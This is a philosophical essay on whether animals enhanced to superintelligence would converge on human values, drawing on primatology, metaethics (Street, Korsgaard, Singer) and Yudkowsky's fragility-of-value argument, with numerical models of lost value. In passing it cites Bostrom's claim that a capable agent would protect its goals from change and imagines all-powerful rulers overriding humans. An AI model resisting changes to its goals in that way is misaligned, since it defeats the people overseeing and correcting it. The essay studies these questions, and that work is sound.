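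If the theory is roughly right, a lot depends on what the magpie finds rewarding. If seeing food disappear into a beak is enough, machines would satisfy the magpie, and a clever one would build better machines. If the reward comes from a companion's apparent pleasure, the machines might stop being rewarding once the magpie understood that they felt nothing. Even this is uncertain, because people can feel sorry for a teddy bear, an example Byrnes gives in *Social drives 1* (2025).

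An enhanced magpie's motives would also depend on whether merely thinking about a companion can produce the reward. Byrnes argues that it can in humans, and that this is how we come to care about friends who are far away. A magpie rewarded by such thoughts could care about flock-mates it would never see, so it might want the whole flock to prosper. If it had to watch the feeding to get the reward, it would not have this reason to care about magpies out of sight.

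The magpie would want all the hungry to eat only if it responded to humans as it does to companions and classed them as friends. People often fail to do this even for other people. They may not notice someone's suffering, or may see the person as an enemy or not really as a person. Sympathy can make this worse, because suffering is unpleasant to watch and looking away is easier than helping. A magpie upset by hunger could therefore avoid seeing hungry people instead of feeding them.

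Wider concern for others might arise as a by-product of a capable brain. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that the brain represents "I am eating" and "she is eating" in similar ways, so the pleasure it expects from one spills over to the other. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that tofu and feta look similar too, but someone who likes only one of them soon learns to tell them apart. The spillover would therefore fade as an animal's brain learned that another's meal does not relieve the animal's own hunger.

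Byrnes seems right that spillover alone is fragile, and an enhanced animal would probably learn the difference faster. A commenter suggested that the spillover could last in very social animals, because their companions' welfare affects their own. But an all-powerful magpie's welfare would no longer depend on anyone else's.

### Upbringing and culture

People enhancing an animal could influence whom it treats as a companion by choosing who raises it. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* notes that goslings normally follow their mother but will follow a boot or a box if they see that instead during a period of a few hours after hatching. In 1998 Keith Kendrick and his colleagues reported an experiment in which sheep raised young goats and goats raised lambs. When the males grew up, they preferred females of their foster mother's species, even after living with their own species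 for three years.

Farmers raise guard dogs among sheep so that the grown dogs stay with the flock and drive off predators. This upbringing leads the dogs to treat sheep as part of their group, but it doesn't make them kind to outsiders. Raising a chimpanzee among people might likewise make it loyal to the people it knows and leave everyone else in danger. Even the people it knows might not be safe. In 2009, Travis, a chimpanzee who had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy, severely injured a friend of his owner.

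Apes raised with language can learn some human ways of judging behaviour. The best-known is Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate by pointing at symbols, at first by watching researchers teach his adoptive mother. He also understood many spoken requests, and *Animals as Communication Partners* mentions that he put soap in the refrigerator when asked. In *Precursors of morality in the use of the symbols 'good' and 'bad'*, Lyn, Franks and Savage-Rumbaugh (2008) found that two bonobos and a chimpanzee with language training used those two symbols in fitting situations, and concluded that the apes and their human companions had developed these values together.

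But an ape that calls biting "bad" may only know that biting gets it into trouble. Savage-Rumbaugh had also helped to raise apes in the programme, so she was not a detached observer. Researchers disagree about how much such an upbringing changes an ape. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, the strongest view is that it transforms the ape's mental development and produces abilities otherwise found only in humans. Even if this view is correct, it is mostly about the ape's abilities rather than its motives.

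Much of human morality comes from culture. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, and reported in 2001 that average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. Many societies also went from accepting slavery to condemning it within a few generations, too quickly for genetic change to explain it. An enhanced animal that absorbed a human culture might therefore acquire much of human morality.

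Children absorb culture partly because they are eager to copy others and win their approval. Byrnes thinks the brain circuit behind compassion also makes people want others to like them, which leads them to follow norms. Apes seem to feel less pressure to fit in. In a 2014 experiment by Daniel Haun and his colleagues, children and apes learned to get a reward by dropping balls into one part of a box, then watched their peers use a different part. Two-year-olds often switched to their peers' part, but chimpanzees and orangutans hardly ever did.

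Enhanced dogs may be more likely than enhanced wolves or chimpanzees to share human values. Ádám Miklósi and his colleagues reported in 2003 that dogs facing a problem they could not solve soon looked to a person, whereas similarly raised wolves seldom did. The difference presumably comes from thousands of years of domestication. An enhanced wolf or chimpanzee would probably understand human morality very well, and might act on it for as long as the animal needed people. An enhanced dog would be more likely to care what people thought of it, but if it had absolute power, it could force them to praise it.

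### Who chooses the next step?

A person can have views about how to be enhanced. A woman offered a much better memory might ask whether it would make her colder towards her children, try a small improvement first, and then refuse to go further. A dolphin probably has no idea that it could become cleverer, so it can't have preferences about how. Its enhancers would decide what to improve and in what order, and their choices could affect what it ended up wanting.

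Suppose one team first improves a chimpanzee's planning while it lives among rivals. It gets very good at winning fights and comes to see other chimpanzees mainly as obstacles. Another team first improves a second chimpanzee's understanding of others' feelings, and improves its planning only after it has had years of close friendship. The two chimpanzees could start out identical and end up equally intelligent, but they would have different motives by the time they were able to reflect on them. Each would then have a reason to protect its own goals from further change, as Bostrom argues almost any capable agent would.

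Letting the animal decide how to alter its own brain too early would be risky. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate certain regions of their own brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats an hour a day to press for either stimulation or food, and some chose stimulation until they starved. A dolphin that could alter its own brain before it understood the danger might similarly lose interest in everything else, including other dolphins. Humans become addicted too, but they can learn about addiction beforehand and decide to avoid it.

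The enhancers could instead stop when the dolphin was about as intelligent as a person, explain the options and ask what it wanted next. This would give it a real say, but its answer would still depend on what they had already done to it. If they had bred it to please people, it might ask them what they would prefer.

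## Would better reasoning lead an animal mind to values like ours?

A dolphin intelligent enough to say what it wants could also ask whether it should want it. People sometimes drop a prejudice after thinking it over, and some have reasoned their way to caring about distant strangers or other species. If reasoning has this effect on any mind, an enhanced animal might come to treat outsiders well even if its ancestors killed them. But reasoning may have had this effect on people only because of the feelings they started with.

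### Do animals have morality or only its materials?

De Waal (2005) argues in *Morality and the Social Instincts* that human morality grew out of social instincts we share with other primates. He argues against what he calls veneer theory, the view that people are selfish by nature and that morality is a thin layer on top. *Primates and Philosophers* (2006) contains his argument and replies from four critics, including the philosophers Christine Korsgaard, Philip Kitcher and Peter Singer.

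De Waal compares empathy to a Russian doll. The core is catching another animal's fear or distress, the next layer is working out what that animal feels, and the outermost is seeing things from its point of view. *Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality* (Pigliucci, 2007) describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys resisted pulling a chain for food once they realised that it gave another monkey an electric shock. In the original study, published in 1964, one monkey stopped pulling for 12 days.

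Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, accepts that animals can be kind but thinks morality also requires normative self-government, the capacity to do something because you think you ought to. A chimpanzee that wants another's banana takes it or is too frightened to, whereas a person can notice the same desire and ask whether it is a good reason to take the banana. On Korsgaard's view, an animal sees the world through its desires but cannot examine them.

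Kitcher similarly thinks that apes act on whichever impulse is strongest. He calls such creatures "wantons", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to London Review of Books' *The Ethical Project*, Kitcher believes that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups, but were always tempted to cheat. He thinks language then let them agree on rules, and groups with better rules did better. He also thinks de Waal is too quick to call human morality a direct outgrowth of ape altruism, because nobody yet knows which kinds of altruism apes have.

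If Kitcher is right, enhanced chimpanzees with language could make rules too. But Cavalieri (2007), in *A Critical Notice on a Book on Primates and Philosophers*, doubts that the large societies that such rules allow are a moral achievement. Ants also live in huge cooperative societies, and some raid other colonies for slaves. Large human societies brought slavery and mass warfare as well as trade, and better rules might only make chimpanzees better at organising raids.

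Singer agrees with most of what de Waal says about our evolutionary past but denies that all of ethics comes from it. He compares ethics to counting, which is useful for survival but leads by logical steps to higher mathematics, which is not.

In his response, de Waal distinguishes three levels of morality: moral feelings, social pressure, and reasoned judgement. Other primates have the feelings, some of the social pressure and very little of the reasoning. Metapsychology's *Primates and Philosophers* reports his complaint that his critics stand at the top of a tower and declare the rest of the building irrelevant. Much of this dispute is about which levels count as morality, which matters less for an enhanced animal because it would have all three. The important question is what judgements an animal with a chimpanzee's feelings would reach if it could reason well.

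The philosopher Mark Rowlands takes a position between de Waal's and Korsgaard's. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he argues that some animals are moral subjects, meaning that they act for moral reasons even though they cannot examine those reasons. If the monkey stopped pulling the chain out of concern for the other monkey, it acted well, but it was still not a moral agent, which Rowlands defines as someone we can hold responsible.

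Recent research on animal norms puts less weight on individual motives. In 2024 Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews and their colleagues proposed that researchers look for patterns of conformity that a community's members actively maintain, for example by punishing or avoiding those who break them. Copying alone does not meet this standard. When a chimpanzee at a Zambian sanctuary began wearing a blade of grass in her ear, most of her group did the same, but they don't seem to have minded if others did not. Flack and de Waal (2000) had suggested that some primates have a "sense of social regularity", which helps them get along without making them fully moral.

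There is a little evidence that chimpanzees notice serious violations of social norms. In 2015 Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues showed captive chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees. The captive chimpanzees watched an infanticide for up to four times as long as other scenes, including other kinds of aggression, but did not become clearly more agitated. They may have been surprised rather than disapproving. Even if chimpanzees do have norms, those norms could give an enhanced chimpanzee a strong sense of duty to its own group, including a duty to join attacks on neighbouring groups.

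### The argument for convergence

The hopeful argument has three premises:

- An enhanced animal could reflect on its own motives.
- Reflection would lead it to make those motives consistent.
- Consistency would require it to extend its concern for its own group to everyone.

If all three are true, it matters much less which animal the scientists start with. A chimpanzee that cared only about its own community would have to change more than a bonobo would, but both would end up caring about people.

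The ability to reflect is the easiest part to grant, because a superintelligent planner would need to understand its own motives to predict its own actions. Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, reconstructs Korsgaard's argument as the claim that rationality is both necessary and sufficient for morality. Rational creatures are aware of the principles they act on, and Korsgaard writes that they "cannot help but assess them". Although her position looks unfavourable to animals, it implies that a chimpanzee that became rational would have to judge its own conduct, as people do. It could still judge badly, or judge well and fail to act on its judgement.

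Nelson objects that Korsgaard's argument uses "rationality" to mean both the freedom we have to assume when deciding what to do and a mental ability that scientists can study from outside. On Nelson's reading of Kant, evidence about the ability cannot settle whether another being has the freedom. This is a problem for anyone who says that animals lack morality, but it also means that intelligence tests could not prove that an enhanced chimpanzee was governing itself by principles rather than cleverly pursuing its strongest impulse.

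A mind can also be aware of a desire without asking whether the desire is justified. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla rarely feels a need to defend this, and a chimpanzee might regard its dislike of strangers in the same way. Reasoning may also be biased. Pigliucci points to evidence that conscious deliberation often just rationalises a decision the brain has already made. If a superintelligent chimpanzee reasoned this way, its intelligence would make it much better at justifying its raids.

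### What consistency requires

Some inconsistencies leave any agent worse off. Suppose a chimpanzee prefers figs to nuts, nuts to honey, and honey to figs, and will give up one grape for each swap to something it likes better. If it starts with figs, a trader can swap them for honey, then nuts, then figs again, leaving it with the same figs and three fewer grapes. A clever chimpanzee would have a good reason to get rid of circular preferences.

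But wanting its own group to prosper and not caring about others would not make a chimpanzee exploitable in this way. The argument for convergence depends on a different kind of consistency, that of treating similar cases alike.

A mind can also resolve an inconsistency in more than one way. Someone who loves dogs and eats pigs could stop eating pigs or start eating dogs. A chimpanzee that felt pity for a neighbour's infant while wanting to kill it could give up the killing or suppress the pity. Logic alone does not determine which motive it should give up, so the result would depend on which one the chimpanzee cared about more.

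### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer defended the step from concern for one's own group to concern for everyone. He begins with a group whose members have to justify their behaviour to one another. If one member takes extra food, the others have no reason to accept "because I am me" as a justification. He has to offer a reason that would apply to anyone in his position. Once he is used to seeing his own interests as one set among many, he can ask why his group's interests should count for more than another group's. Every group can claim to be special, so the claim gives no impartial reason to favour any of them. The same reasoning extends to other species that can suffer.

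Singer's account seems a fairly good description of how some people have changed their minds. However, the process he describes starts with the habit of justifying oneself to others, and a lone superintelligent chimpanzee would not have to justify itself to anyone. The habit would have to come from its upbringing or from a society of equals.

Favouring one's own group can also be a general principle. A chimpanzee could hold that everyone should put their own companions first, and accept that its neighbours are right to do the same. De Waal defends a milder partiality, writing that "Loyalty is a moral duty". He pictures our duties as a floating pyramid with the self at the top, then family, community, humanity and all life. The lower levels surface only when there are enough resources to go round. An all-powerful chimpanzee would have enormous resources, which is mildly encouraging, but those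 resources would help outsiders only if the chimpanzee already had some concern for them.

Singer developed a further argument with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in 2012, which Dale and Saad (2024) describe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* as a claim that evolution undermines some of our values but not others. Evolution explains why we favour ourselves whether or not we are right to, so the strength of that preference is poor evidence that it is justified. Caring equally about everyone would not have helped our ancestors to reproduce, so its appeal must have another source, which Singer and de Lazari-Radek think is reason. If they are right, a sufficiently rational chimpanzee should feel the appeal too.

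The philosopher Guy Kahane replied in 2014 that the argument undermines more than its proponents want. Anyone who cares equally about everyone still needs a view of what is good for each individual, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, and evolution can easily explain why we value those. Impartial concern may also have another source: people may have generalised an evolved sympathy for companions, with help from religion and philosophy. Reason would then have helped produce impartial concern, but only because there was sympathy to generalise.

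### Petersen's coherent superintelligence

Petersen argues that a superintelligence would have a fair chance of becoming ethical without anyone making it so. He points out that almost any interesting goal is incomplete. A machine told to maximise paperclips would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long is still a clip. Its designers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out what its goal is. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the most coherent fit between its goals and its beliefs about the world.

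Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen borrows the example of Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense, like a man Parfit described, is indifferent to what happens to her on future Tuesdays, so she books surgery for a Tuesday and saves a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she may need to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen takes this as a sign that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves.

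Software can copy and modify itself, which would blur the line between a machine's future self and its descendant. The machine should therefore see that it is carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers. Those designers' goals are bound up with other people's, so the machine would have no natural place to stop adding goals. It would end up looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

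Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He makes an exception for goals so simple and precise that the machine would not need to work them out. He also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection, originally raised against Korsgaard, that a tyrant like Caligula could coherently aim to maximise suffering.

The argument's first steps fit an animal better than a paperclip machine. A magpie's urge to feed its companions is vague and competes with hunger, fear and other urges, so an enhanced magpie would have to decide what it wanted. But the step from its own goals to those of its predecessors is much weaker. An animal's motives come from natural selection, which had no intentions for the animal to respect. People who learn why sexual desire evolved do not conclude that they should have as many children as possible. Scientists who enhanced a chimpanzee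 would have intentions, but the chimpanzee could understand them without adopting them.

Two things can be clearly different even without a sharp boundary between them, as day and night are. An emulated chimpanzee that had made a thousand copies of itself might care about every copy and still be indifferent to people. Petersen's argument therefore gives some reason to expect an enhanced animal to make its goals more coherent, but little reason to expect it to adopt ours.

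### What a coherent lion would want

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can discover facts and find means to ends, but cannot supply an end by itself. He thought it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows that a superintelligence could have such a preference. On Hume's view, better reasoning would make a chimpanzee more effective and better informed, but would change its final goals only if an existing desire gave it a reason to change them.

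Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives an evolutionary version of this argument. She thinks we form many of our values by reflecting on and endorsing simpler tendencies that other animals share. A chimpanzee seems to feel that another's help calls for help in return, even though it could not put this into words. If those tendencies had been very different, our considered values would have been different too.

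Street asks us to imagine that humans had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel called on to kill offspring that were not their own, and females would not resent this for long. Or we might have evolved like social insects, and seen our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community. Darwin made much the same point with hive-bees.

Suppose one of these lions became a philosopher. He notices that he loves his own cubs but kills other males' cubs, and asks whether this is inconsistent. He decides it is not, because his principle is that fathers should protect their own young. He then learns that the other cubs suffer and their mothers are distressed. These facts would count against the killing if he cared about suffering in general, but he has no such value to test his principle against. Street argues that when we reflect on our values, we always judge some by others,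 so we never get entirely outside the set we began with.

Real animals may have more motives that could lead to values like ours than this imaginary lion does. Lionesses often fight to protect their cubs, and in a civilisation of enhanced lions they could demand a rule against killing cubs. Chimpanzees have conflicting motives, and a small amount of sympathy for outsiders could grow once a chimpanzee no longer had to compete with them. Still, a chimpanzee could become completely coherent while valuing gratitude, loyalty and its own young, and giving no weight to strangers. Many human societies have had fairly similar moral codes.

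### The Darwinian dilemma

Street mainly argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, even after full reflection. A realist would say that cruelty is wrong even if every human and every chimpanzee came to approve of it. If there are such facts, very different minds could converge on the same values.

Street's argument starts from how evolution influenced human values. Nearly everyone thinks that their survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should repay favours. Other values are logically possible, but creatures that thought they should harm those who helped them, for example, would have lost their allies and left fewer descendants. Street claims that evolution shaped our basic tendencies, which then strongly influenced what we believe on reflection, but not that genes fix our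 opinions. Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the moral truth, and Street thinks that neither of the possible answers works.

Realists could say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about what is valuable. In that case, our values would match the truth only by chance, so most of them are probably wrong. A realist may answer that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we reflect using other values, which evolution has influenced just as much. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

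Realists could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street argues that this tracking account is bad science. She prefers what she calls the adaptive link account, in which a value works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It connects a situation with a response that tends to help the animal reproduce. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not they were right.

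Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it does not need independent moral facts. It is clearer, because we can see how noticing a fire keeps an animal alive, but not how noticing an abstract moral fact would. It also explains more, including our tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now think is wrong, and the absence of useless values, such as treating the colour purple as a reason to scream.

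Some realists identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about happiness, which animals could detect. Street argues that if people had evolved to value something else, they would have identified moral facts with different natural ones. A realist has to say that one identification is correct whatever anyone values, and must still explain how evolution led us to it.

Street's own solution is constructivism, the view that what a creature has reason to do depends on which of its values would survive its own fullest reflection. On this view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up this belief after testing it against everything else he values. But a chimpanzee that would still hold the same belief after equally careful reflection is not mistaken.

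### How realists reply

David Enoch and Knut Skarsaune both argue that evolution could have led us towards moral truths even if our ancestors never detected them. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for whoever feels it. Evolution made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food, friendship and the welfare of our children. We came to value these things because we enjoy them. If pleasure is good, these things are good too, so many of our values are correct. Enoch instead assumes that survival is good.

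A natural objection is that this assumes the kind of belief that evolution has put in doubt. Skarsaune answers that if pleasure is not usually good and pain is not usually bad, then many or most of our values are wrong, and realists should admit it. This seems a fair defence of realism against the charge that it leads to scepticism, but it does not prove that pleasure is good.

Skarsaune's assumption also does little to reassure people who are worried about an enhanced chimpanzee, because it concerns what is good for the individual who feels the pleasure. It would make the chimpanzee right to avoid its own pain, but would not give the chimpanzee any reason to spare humans from pain. That would require pain to be bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it, a stronger claim that Skarsaune deliberately leaves out.

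Singer's comparison of ethics with mathematics suggests that evolution gave us a general ability to reason because it was useful, and that we can now use this ability to discover moral truths that were never useful. If so, an enhanced chimpanzee could discover them too. But the comparison is less convincing because moral philosophers often continue to disagree even when they understand one another's arguments, while mathematicians who check the same proof nearly always agree about whether it works.

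In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account, on which evolution produced sensitivity to moral facts, and argues that the main objections to it fail. If evolution did this in animals, chimpanzees might already have some of this sensitivity. A tracking theory would then need to explain why evolution also led males of many mammal species to kill infants.

Other critics think Street's argument proves too much, because evolution shaped our standards for what to believe as well as what to do. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that an argument against independent reasons for action must also work against independent reasons for belief, a conclusion that is very hard to accept. Street suspects that her argument does extend to reasons for belief, so she doesn't see this as a refutation.

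None of these replies settles the dispute. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Predictions of how an enhanced chimpanzee would reason about morality should therefore not rely on a single view.

### What each view predicts for an enhanced chimpanzee

Constructivism has two rows in the table below because Street and Korsgaard expect different things from reflection. Street, following Hume, starts from whatever a creature happens to value, while Korsgaard, following Immanuel Kant, starts from what any rational agent must accept in order to act at all.

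| View | What makes a moral claim true | Likely result of better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes | The chimpanzee may discover that outsiders matter, if they do and it can find out |
| Kantian constructivism | What every rational agent is committed to | The chimpanzee comes to respect all rational agents |
| Humean constructivism | Which of a creature's own values survive full reflection | The chimpanzee ends up with a more coherent version of its own values |
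| Relativism | The norms of a particular society | The chimpanzee learns that different norms hold in different societies |

Kantian constructivism would be the most reassuring view for humans, because it implies that an animal's starting values hardly matter. Korsgaard argues that anyone who pursues goals must value their own capacity to choose them, and that this commits them to valuing the same capacity in others. The second step is harder to defend, because a chimpanzee might value its ability to choose only because the ability is its own, much as a parent can treasure one child without treasuring all children. Gibbard's Caligula is also a problem for this step, since he seems able to choose and plan without valuing anyone else's choices.

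Humean constructivism predicts that an enhanced animal would share only some of our values. Dale and Saad point out that on this kind of view, different courses of evolution would lead to different moral facts. An enhanced chimpanzee and a human might agree about friendship and gratitude but disagree about strangers, and neither would be mistaken. People could still oppose the chimpanzee, but they could not expect to persuade it by pointing out an error in its reasoning.

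Relativism gives even less guidance. A chimpanzee raised among people might count as a member of human society, and human norms would then apply to it. But relativism gives it no reason to remain a member, and a sole ruler may not belong to any society.

Moral realism does not specify which moral claims are true. An enhanced chimpanzee that discovered the moral truth might reject some things that humans value. For example, it might conclude that farming animals is a terrible wrong and force people to stop. Many people would strongly object, even if the chimpanzee was right. So if two minds were both reasoning towards the moral truth, the one that got further could have values less like those of most humans.

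### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even if there are moral facts and an enhanced chimpanzee knows all of them, it might not act on them. Street assumes internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, without defending it at length. Other philosophers reject this view. The realist David Brink, for example, argued in 1989 that an amoralist is possible, someone who knows what is right and does not care. A chimpanzee like this might become a great expert on morality without caring about it, as an atheist might with church law.

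Internalism would offer less protection than it appears to. It implies that a chimpanzee unmoved by a judgement has not made a real moral judgement, but the chimpanzee could still predict exactly which actions people would call wrong, and do them anyway. Most internalists also accept that the motivation can be weak, so a chimpanzee that sincerely thought it wrong to destroy a city might do it because it wanted the land more.

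Studies of people suggest that moral reasoning can change behaviour, though not by much. In a survey of American professors that Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, about 60% of those who specialised in ethics thought it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

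A later experiment, by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer, was more encouraging. They assigned some university students to read and discuss an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, and others an argument about charity. Meat fell from 52% to 45% of campus food purchases in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The students probably already disliked the thought of animals suffering, so the argument could appeal to an existing concern. A chimpanzee that was indifferent to outsiders could understand an argument for sparing them as well as the students understood theirs, but have no such concern.

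## How much is lost if a mind shares only some human values?

An enhanced chimpanzee might love its friends and enjoy playing with them, yet not care about strangers even after understanding every argument for sparing them. It would then share only some human values. A future it controlled could be mostly good with one serious flaw, or that flaw could spoil nearly everything else.

### The argument that value is fragile

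The fragility of value is the claim that a future shaped by most, but not all, of what humans value could lose nearly all its worth. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky predicts that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals inherit human morality in detail, along with what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people criticise and revise their moral views.

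Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It would find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A second mind enjoys the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but does not care whether it has really done so, so it would have these feelings forever without a discovery or a friend. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this third mind is possible.

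Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the problem to dialling a phone number. He says that getting nine of the ten digits right may not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to him. The remark, quoted in Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, comes from his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. A shorter version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), concludes that the builders of a powerful AI should have it learn human values in detail, because no simple design will do.

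The argument assumes that human values are many and do not reduce to one another. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to want for their own sake, which includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, achievement, peace and adventure. Our evolved drives now work separately, so there is no reason to expect a single principle behind them.

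Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily get bored. Any mind has to explore to find out what is best, but exploring is only a means. A pure optimizer new to a city would try different restaurants until it knew which was best, then eat there every night. Humans would still want some variety, which he thinks is a quirk of how we evolved.

He thinks the loss of some values would not be fatal. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list of values we must not lose, and he adds that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few. His view is therefore less pessimistic about enhanced animals than it first appears. An enhanced monkey would probably be conscious, and it might well get bored too, since ordinary monkeys will work for a glimpse of something outside their box. It is more doubtful whether it would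 feel sympathy, at least towards outsiders.

### Adding, multiplying and the scarcest good

How much a missing value matters depends on how goods combine. Suppose a future contains ten equally important goods, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (ideal). Eight score 1 and two score 0.01.

Suppose we score ten equally important goods from 0 to 1, and eight score 1 while the other two score 0.01. If goods add up, each contributes up to a tenth of the total. The eight contribute 0.8 and the other two 0.002, so about 80% of the value remains. If goods multiply, we can raise each score to the power of 0.1, which gives them equal weight, and multiply the results. This gives 0.01^0.2, so about 40% remains. If the total equals the lowest score, 1% remains.

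These are all special cases of a formula that economists use for goods that can partly replace one another:

*V* = (0.1 × *x*₁^ρ + 0.1 × *x*₂^ρ + … + 0.1 × *x*₁₀^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *V* is the total value, each *x* is the score of one good, and ρ measures how easily plenty of one good makes up for a lack of another. The table shows the value left for different choices of ρ when two goods are nearly absent and when five are.

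| How far goods can replace one another | ρ | Two goods at 1% | Five goods at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely (goods add) | 1 | 80% | 51% |
| Fairly easily | 0.5 | 67% | 30% |
| Partly (goods multiply) | Approaching 0 | 40% | 10% |
| With difficulty | −1 | 5% | 2% |
| Not at all (the scarcest good decides) | Approaching −∞ | 1% | 1% |

So two people could agree about which goods a chimpanzee's future would lack and still disagree about whether that future kept most of its value or hardly any.

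In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill favours multiplying the scores without exponents, which is harsher. In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. In another model, five factors are each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. Three-quarters of possible futures then score below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand reach about 0.48.

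Leaving out the exponents lowers the six-factor future's score from about 0.53 to 0.021. Without them, a world with ten goods, all at half their ideal level, would score about 0.1%, and counting one of those goods as two, each half-realised, would lower the score further. This seems too harsh, since the result depends on how long a list we happen to write. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give a good example of how one problem can outweigh many advantages. Someone with severe depression may have good relationships and plenty of money, yet their life may be closer to an average one than to the best.

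Different goods probably contribute to value in different ways. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of everything else, because a friendship between two machines that feel nothing is arguably worth nothing. Music seems closer to adding value, since people who don't enjoy it can still have excellent lives. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive largely because the things he removes (novelty, contact with reality and consciousness) affect the worth of almost everything else.

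### A chimpanzee without concern for strangers

Suppose an enhanced chimpanzee keeps its attachments and its love of play but has almost no concern for strangers. If its future lacks only fairness and kindness to outsiders, the column for two goods applies. Its future would probably lack more than two, because storytelling and work for later generations have no known counterpart in animals. If half of the ten goods were nearly absent, adding the goods would leave about half of the value, and multiplying them would leave about a tenth.

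It matters a great deal whether a good is missing completely. If goods multiplied and the chimpanzee had no concern for strangers, its total would be zero, however well it did on everything else. Raising the two low scores from 1% to 10% would lift the total from 40% to 63%. Even slight sympathy for outsiders could therefore be worth a lot, provided it survived enhancement.

Concern for strangers is one of the ten goods, but it also affects who gets the other nine. A chimpanzee that gave 200 companions everything they wanted and left eight billion people to starve would have created friendship and play for almost nobody. If it instead killed everyone and filled the planet with happy chimpanzees, nearly all the inhabitants would have friends and play. The models might give that world a high score because they measure only the final result, not the killing that led to it.

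If the chimpanzee did respect strangers, its lack of interest in mathematics or music would hardly matter, because people could provide these for themselves in whatever part of the world it left to them. A ruler's concern for outsiders can protect goods that the ruler doesn't value, so losing this one value would probably reduce the total by more than a tenth.

### Are humans this different from one another?

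People often disagree about values, yet most of us would not expect a world run according to our neighbour's values to be worthless. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with blissful experiences that had no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends' values would ruin the future.

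Carlsmith also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of difference. Each removes a whole value, so they don't show that every small difference would be disastrous. That conclusion requires a more general argument, which Carlsmith reconstructs from a principle called extremal Goodhart. According to this principle, two goals that agree in ordinary circumstances can diverge when a powerful agent pursues one of them to the extreme.

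Ordinary chimpanzees that groom each other a lot, for example, tend to be friends. But a superintelligent chimpanzee that wanted as much grooming as possible might breed animals that did nothing else and had no friends.

Human moral theories can diverge in the same way. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then end in different cities. Under any of these theories, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Alexander jokes that, taken to extremes, one theory would require filling the universe with rats on heroin, and another would require everyone to sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

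Carlsmith objects that this argument applies to human minds too. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure might have slightly different ideas of what perfect pleasure is, and each would then regard the other's ideal universe as almost worthless. But he thinks many humans would create something much better than paperclips. If so, value can survive some differences in values, though whether it can survive those between a human and a bonobo is an open question.

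However, experience with human neighbours is limited evidence, because no neighbour has ever had complete control of the future. Other people, scarce resources and a short life keep most of us from taking our goals to extremes. The argument is also weaker for a mind whose desires have limits. A chimpanzee that wanted only a safe forest and a few dozen companions could be fully satisfied with a small part of the planet.

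### Substitutes and happy minds

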